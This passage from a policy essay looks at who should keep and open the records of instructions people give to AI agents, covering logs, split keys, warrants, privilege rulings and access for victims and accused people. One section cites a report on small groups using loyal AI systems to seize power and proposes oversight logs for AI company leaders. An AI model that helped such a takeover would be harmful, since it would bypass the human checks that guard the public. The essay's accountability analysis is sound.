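On a fast desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 milliseconds if the agent only read something and about 1.3 milliseconds otherwise. The program handled about 400 actions a second, far more than one person's agents need. Long logs are a bigger problem. A test with 100,000 entries proved impractical because the program reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry. Someone whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in just over three months, long before a tax inspection. Zhang calls this a fixable engineering problem.

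The design is meant to protect owners from their agents, and its more serious weakness for attribution is that it doesn't stop owners from tampering with the log. An owner with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang acknowledges this and proposes secure hardware and publishing the tree's root elsewhere as future defences. The log also contains what agents report having done, which the program doesn't check against the outside world. The log covers actions and approvals but not the owner's typed instructions, which would need a separate record.

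A log that principals control would benefit the honest ones, but nobody should rely on it as the only copy, because a guilty principal could wipe it.

### The other party, an independent body and the state

A review site, insurer or tax authority sees the result of an instruction but rarely the instruction itself. Its records are still a useful check because the principal and the deployer can't rewrite them. In Nguyen and Husain's design, an organisation that receives a request from another organisation's agent logs what it allowed the agent to do.

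The other party could also hold a hash of the instruction. An insurer might require a hash of the instructions behind each claim an agent prepares, and ask for the text if the claim looked odd. A claimant who couldn't produce matching text would have to explain why. The hash would have to come from the deployer or the provider, since a dishonest claimant could hash an innocent instruction instead. This arrangement suits insurers because they can withhold payment. A review site has less power over a reviewer who claims not to have used an agent.

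An independent body would have less reason to tamper, but it would be an attractive target for thieves if it held everyone's text. It would be safer if it held only hashes or controlled access to text held elsewhere. Finance has a precedent in SEC Rule 17a-4, which for years required brokers with electronic records to appoint an outside party that could retrieve them for regulators. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, a broker can designate one of its own executives instead, which is cheaper but puts access back inside the firm.

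For everyday dishonesty, someone other than the state should hold the records, and the state should have to request the particular record it needs. The state can compel disclosure and is unlikely to go out of business, but a government archive of what people type to their agents would tempt later governments to look up their critics. The archive could also be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

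### When the custodian is the suspect

Suppose a manager has the company's AI agent inflate invoices, and the company keeps the only record. The people who decide whether to search it may report to that manager. They could find nothing, or only the message from the junior employee who passed on the order.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how a computational biology laboratory tests AI agents. They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures that others shaped. They recommend that organisations deploying agents insist on access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. When the deployer is the suspect, someone outside it needs the same rights. Employees should also be able to keep a copy of their own instructions, with a hash stored outside the company, so that the employer can't later produce a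 different version.

Cases where an AI company's leaders instruct its own models are harder, because the company is both provider and deployer and no outside firm receives the instructions. The leaders may also control the staff who run the logs, and may have access to versions of the model with weaker safeguards.

The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme version of this problem, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. Loyal AI systems could replace those people. The report's recommendations include security against unauthorised access to models without guardrails, and disclosure of how AI companies use their computing power. Logging how the companies' leaders use AI would complement both measures. It would also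 help with more ordinary misconduct, such as a chief executive using the company's model to mislead investors.

Such a log would have to meet conditions that an ordinary workplace log need not:

- No leader can switch it off or exempt an account alone.
- An outside body receives its hashes at short intervals.
- The people who read it report to someone the leaders can't dismiss.

The case for reading leaders' instructions is much stronger than the case for reading everyone's, because leaders have more power to do harm and there are few of them. If 20 leaders gave 100 instructions each a day, one reviewer who spent two minutes on each could check a tenth of each day's instructions in just under seven hours. The reviewer would see trade secrets, so the company would want strict confidentiality, but companies already let financial auditors see sensitive information on those terms.

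A leader could still ask an aide to type the order, or use another company's model. Comparing the log with the company's total computing use could expose a large hidden operation, such as a thousand agents working for a month, but not a single unlogged conversation, which uses far too little computing power to notice.

### Splitting the key

Records can be stored so that no custodian can open them alone, which means nobody has to trust a single custodian. For example, the provider could store the shop owner's instructions in encrypted form without holding the key. Software would split the key into three shares and give one each to the owner, a court-appointed body and an auditor. Any two of them could open the record by combining their shares, but one share alone would reveal nothing.

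The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. Each key-holder gets one point on it:

- the owner gets (1, 11);
- the court-appointed body gets (2, 15);
- the auditor gets (3, 19).

Together, the court body and the auditor can work out that the line rises by 4 for each step, so its height at x = 0 is 15 − 2 × 4 = 7, which is the key. The auditor alone has only one point, and a line through one point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that reveals nothing about the size of the key.

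If the owner is accused and wants to produce the record, the owner and the auditor can open it without going to court. If the owner refuses, the court body and the auditor can open it together.

| Abuse | Does the split prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| A thief copies the provider's archive | Yes, unless the thief also gets two shares |
| The provider's staff browse customers' old instructions | Yes, if the provider has deleted the readable text |
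| A guilty owner destroys their share | Yes, the other two still work |
| The auditor searches for something interesting | Yes, the auditor can't do it alone |
| The auditor and the court body collude, or a government pressures both | No |
| The provider secretly keeps a readable copy | No |
| The provider deletes the encrypted text | No, though a hash held elsewhere would show that something had existed |
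| The deployer supplies a doctored instruction for encryption | No |
| Somebody leaks the text after a lawful opening | No |

In an office, who can read the records depends on who chooses the key-holders. If the employer holds the principal's share and also hires the auditor, it effectively controls two shares and can read everything its staff typed. The employee should hold the principal's share, and the court should choose the auditor. Each conversation also needs its own key, so that opening one about fake reviews doesn't also open five years of other conversations.

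Encryption would also prevent the provider from searching old sessions for a planted code. As a compromise, the provider could leave the text readable for a few days before encrypting it. This would reduce privacy only for recent conversations.

The whole arrangement would be expensive to run for minor wrongdoing such as fake product reviews. It makes more sense for cases involving employers, public bodies or the leaders of AI companies, where whoever holds the records is a plausible suspect.

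### Warrants

Without a split key, access depends mostly on the law, and US law on AI conversations is unsettled. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned 127 days of phone-location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the Court reasoned that people don't really choose to share this information, because phones are indispensable and create the data automatically.

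Prompts fit that reasoning less well because people type them deliberately, so e-mail is a closer comparison. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needs a warrant for e-mails stored by a provider. An article by Best Lawyers argues that prompts deserve the same protection because users also write them and entrust them to a company. This seems right, especially for instructions full of private background.

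It is also uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI providers. This 1986 law generally forbids certain communication and computing services to disclose the contents of users' messages. Police can obtain the contents with a warrant, but the Act has no matching exception for a private party with a subpoena. So if it covers AI providers, it protects users against both the police and people who sue them. According to Stanford CIS, the affidavit for the ChatGPT warrant treated prompts and responses as contents covered by the Act, but didn't make clear which kind of service OpenAI was. The wording may simply have come from a template for e-mail warrants.

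A warrant can also be much broader than it looks. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the ChatGPT warrant a reverse search, because it started from prompts and sought an unknown user. If investigators already have the exact words of a prompt, they may reach a single account. But a warrant for "everyone who asked for fake reviews" would require searching everyone's conversations and would produce false matches.

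### Lawsuits

In a civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that these can include chatbot logs, but that the Stored Communications Act limits subpoenas to third parties. Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence* calls a subpoena to an AI provider initially a "dead end" for content. The law firm recommends asking the opposing party for the records and questioning that party under oath.

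That works if the opponent kept the conversation. A shop owner who has deleted it can't hand it over, just as Krafton's chief executive couldn't. US law therefore tends to make the victim seek the record from the person with the best reason to destroy it. The Act also lets a provider disclose messages if the user consents, and some courts have ordered litigants to consent, but this helps only if the provider still has a copy.

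When the provider is itself the defendant, it has to produce the logs directly, as OpenAI did in the newspapers' copyright case.

### Legal privilege

The law can bar investigators from reading some records even when they can find them. US attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The separate work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

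Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In November 2025, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents containing his exchanges with Claude. He had used Claude to outline possible defences after learning he was the target of the investigation, and he later shared the results with his lawyers. The government agreed not to read the documents until the judge decided whether they were privileged.

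Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that the documents Heppner had made with Claude weren't protected by attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, so Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality. He also hadn't used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff found this last point a closer call, and said that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. The work-product rule didn't apply either, because the lawyers hadn't requested the documents and the documents didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy.

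Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the Heppner ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can offer. They ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would also lose privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning extends to some business AI services, and advises companies to have lawyers supervise any legal use of AI.

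Other courts have been more protective. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes four civil decisions, all upholding work-product protection for AI-assisted preparation.

| Case | Who used AI | What the court decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal, Michigan) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | She didn't have to hand over her AI materials |
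| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal, Colorado) | The plaintiff in an employment case | Protected the analysis, but required the name of any AI tool used on confidential material |
| *Tate v. Legacy* (Texas) | A company with lawyers | Protected genuine work product and ordered the other pages produced |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York) | A defendant without a lawyer | Blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for his whole account |

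These courts reasoned that a chatbot is a tool, and that people lose work-product protection by giving material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get. The judge in *Assini* also thought it reasonable to expect some privacy from such tools, but Rakoff had quoted another ruling that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose. Lee and colleagues regard *Heppner* as an outlier limited to its facts. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* likewise stresses that the plaintiff in *Warner* represented herself, whereas Heppner had lawyers and used Claude without their direction.

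The disagreement matters less for instructions than for requests for legal advice. "Post 40 five-star reviews from invented buyers" is neither a request for legal advice nor preparation for a lawsuit, so none of these decisions would protect it. If the owner asks a month later, "What should I tell the regulator?", some courts might protect that question. If both are in the same archive, somebody other than the investigator should separate them before the investigator reads it. In Heppner's case, the government set the disputed documents aside until the judge ruled, which is a sensible model.

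#### An "AI privilege"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" that would make talking to an AI more like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People do tell chatbots the kinds of things they tell doctors, and many can't afford a lawyer. OpenAI would also benefit, since it would have to hand over fewer conversations in court.

In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited the law professor Ira Robbins's article *Against an AI Privilege*, which argues that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship. A lawyer is licensed, owes the client duties and can be disciplined, none of which is true of an AI model.

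A privilege for everything typed to an AI would make instruction records nearly useless to investigators. A narrower privilege, covering requests for legal or medical advice but not orders to act, would hinder them much less. US law already denies attorney-client privilege to people who use a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud, and an AI privilege could have the same exception. But the best evidence of the fraud may be in the protected conversation. When this happens with lawyers' files, a judge reads them privately once there is some reason to suspect fraud. Courts could do the same in a large case, but not for every suspicious review.

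### Victims

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, whose chatbot the killer had used. The company had banned her account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another.

OpenAI fought to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a federal judge in California ordered their release on 3 December, except for passages on weapons and explosives. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, but didn't rule that it doesn't apply, so the question remains open for other cases. The judge also noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the logs.

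A regulator has also had trouble getting information. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and that the company is challenging the order. OpenAI may have good legal arguments, but the logs bear on its own conduct, so it is a poor judge of who should see them.

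The victims in Tumbler Ridge could get the logs through a major lawsuit. A café that loses customers to a rival's fake reviews can't realistically sue an AI company, and it doesn't need the rival's chat history. An authorised body could check the record and tell the café only whether somebody ordered the reviews and, if so, who. If the café then took the rival to court, it could ask for the text of the instruction. There would rarely be a reason to publish the conversation.

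### Auditors

Auditors can check whether custodians follow the rules without reading many instructions. They mainly need a log of who opened which record, when and on what grounds. If 5 per cent of openings were improper, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An auditor could also compare the custodian's records with the hashes held outside the custodian's control to see whether anything had changed. These checks are easy to run, so custodians have little excuse for refusing them.

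### The accused

People accused of ordering wrongdoing should see the messages around the incriminating line, the deployer's standing instructions and the record of logins, because any of these could change the line's meaning. For example, an employee who typed "do the same for the March invoices" may have been referring to a manager's plan.

The employee may be unable to get the manager's messages, though. Rebecca Wexler's *Privacy as Privilege* (2021) explains that US courts have read the Stored Communications Act as blocking subpoenas from criminal defendants to providers, although prosecutors can get the same messages with a warrant. Wexler argues that the courts have misread the Act. If it covers AI providers and this reading stands, prosecutors could use an instruction record to help convict an employee who has no way to get the record that would clear them. A scheme that gives investigators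 access should therefore let a judge order the same search for the defence.

Principals should also be able to use their own records to prove their innocence, which is the benefit honest people have most reason to want. But they shouldn't be allowed to show only the parts that help them. In the earlier example of the padded expense claim, "file the receipts in this folder" proves little by itself, because the next message might have been "and add a few taxi rides". The employee should have to open everything sent to the agent for that claim, with an outside hash to confirm that nothing is missing.

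However, nobody should have to open their record to clear themselves of suspicion. If employers could demand this, refusing would soon look like a confession, and an employee questioned about a taxi receipt would have to reveal their medical appointments. A court or employer should draw no conclusion from a principal's refusal to open a record voluntarily, or from the absence of a record that no rule required. An investigator with good grounds can still ask the court-appointed body to open a record.
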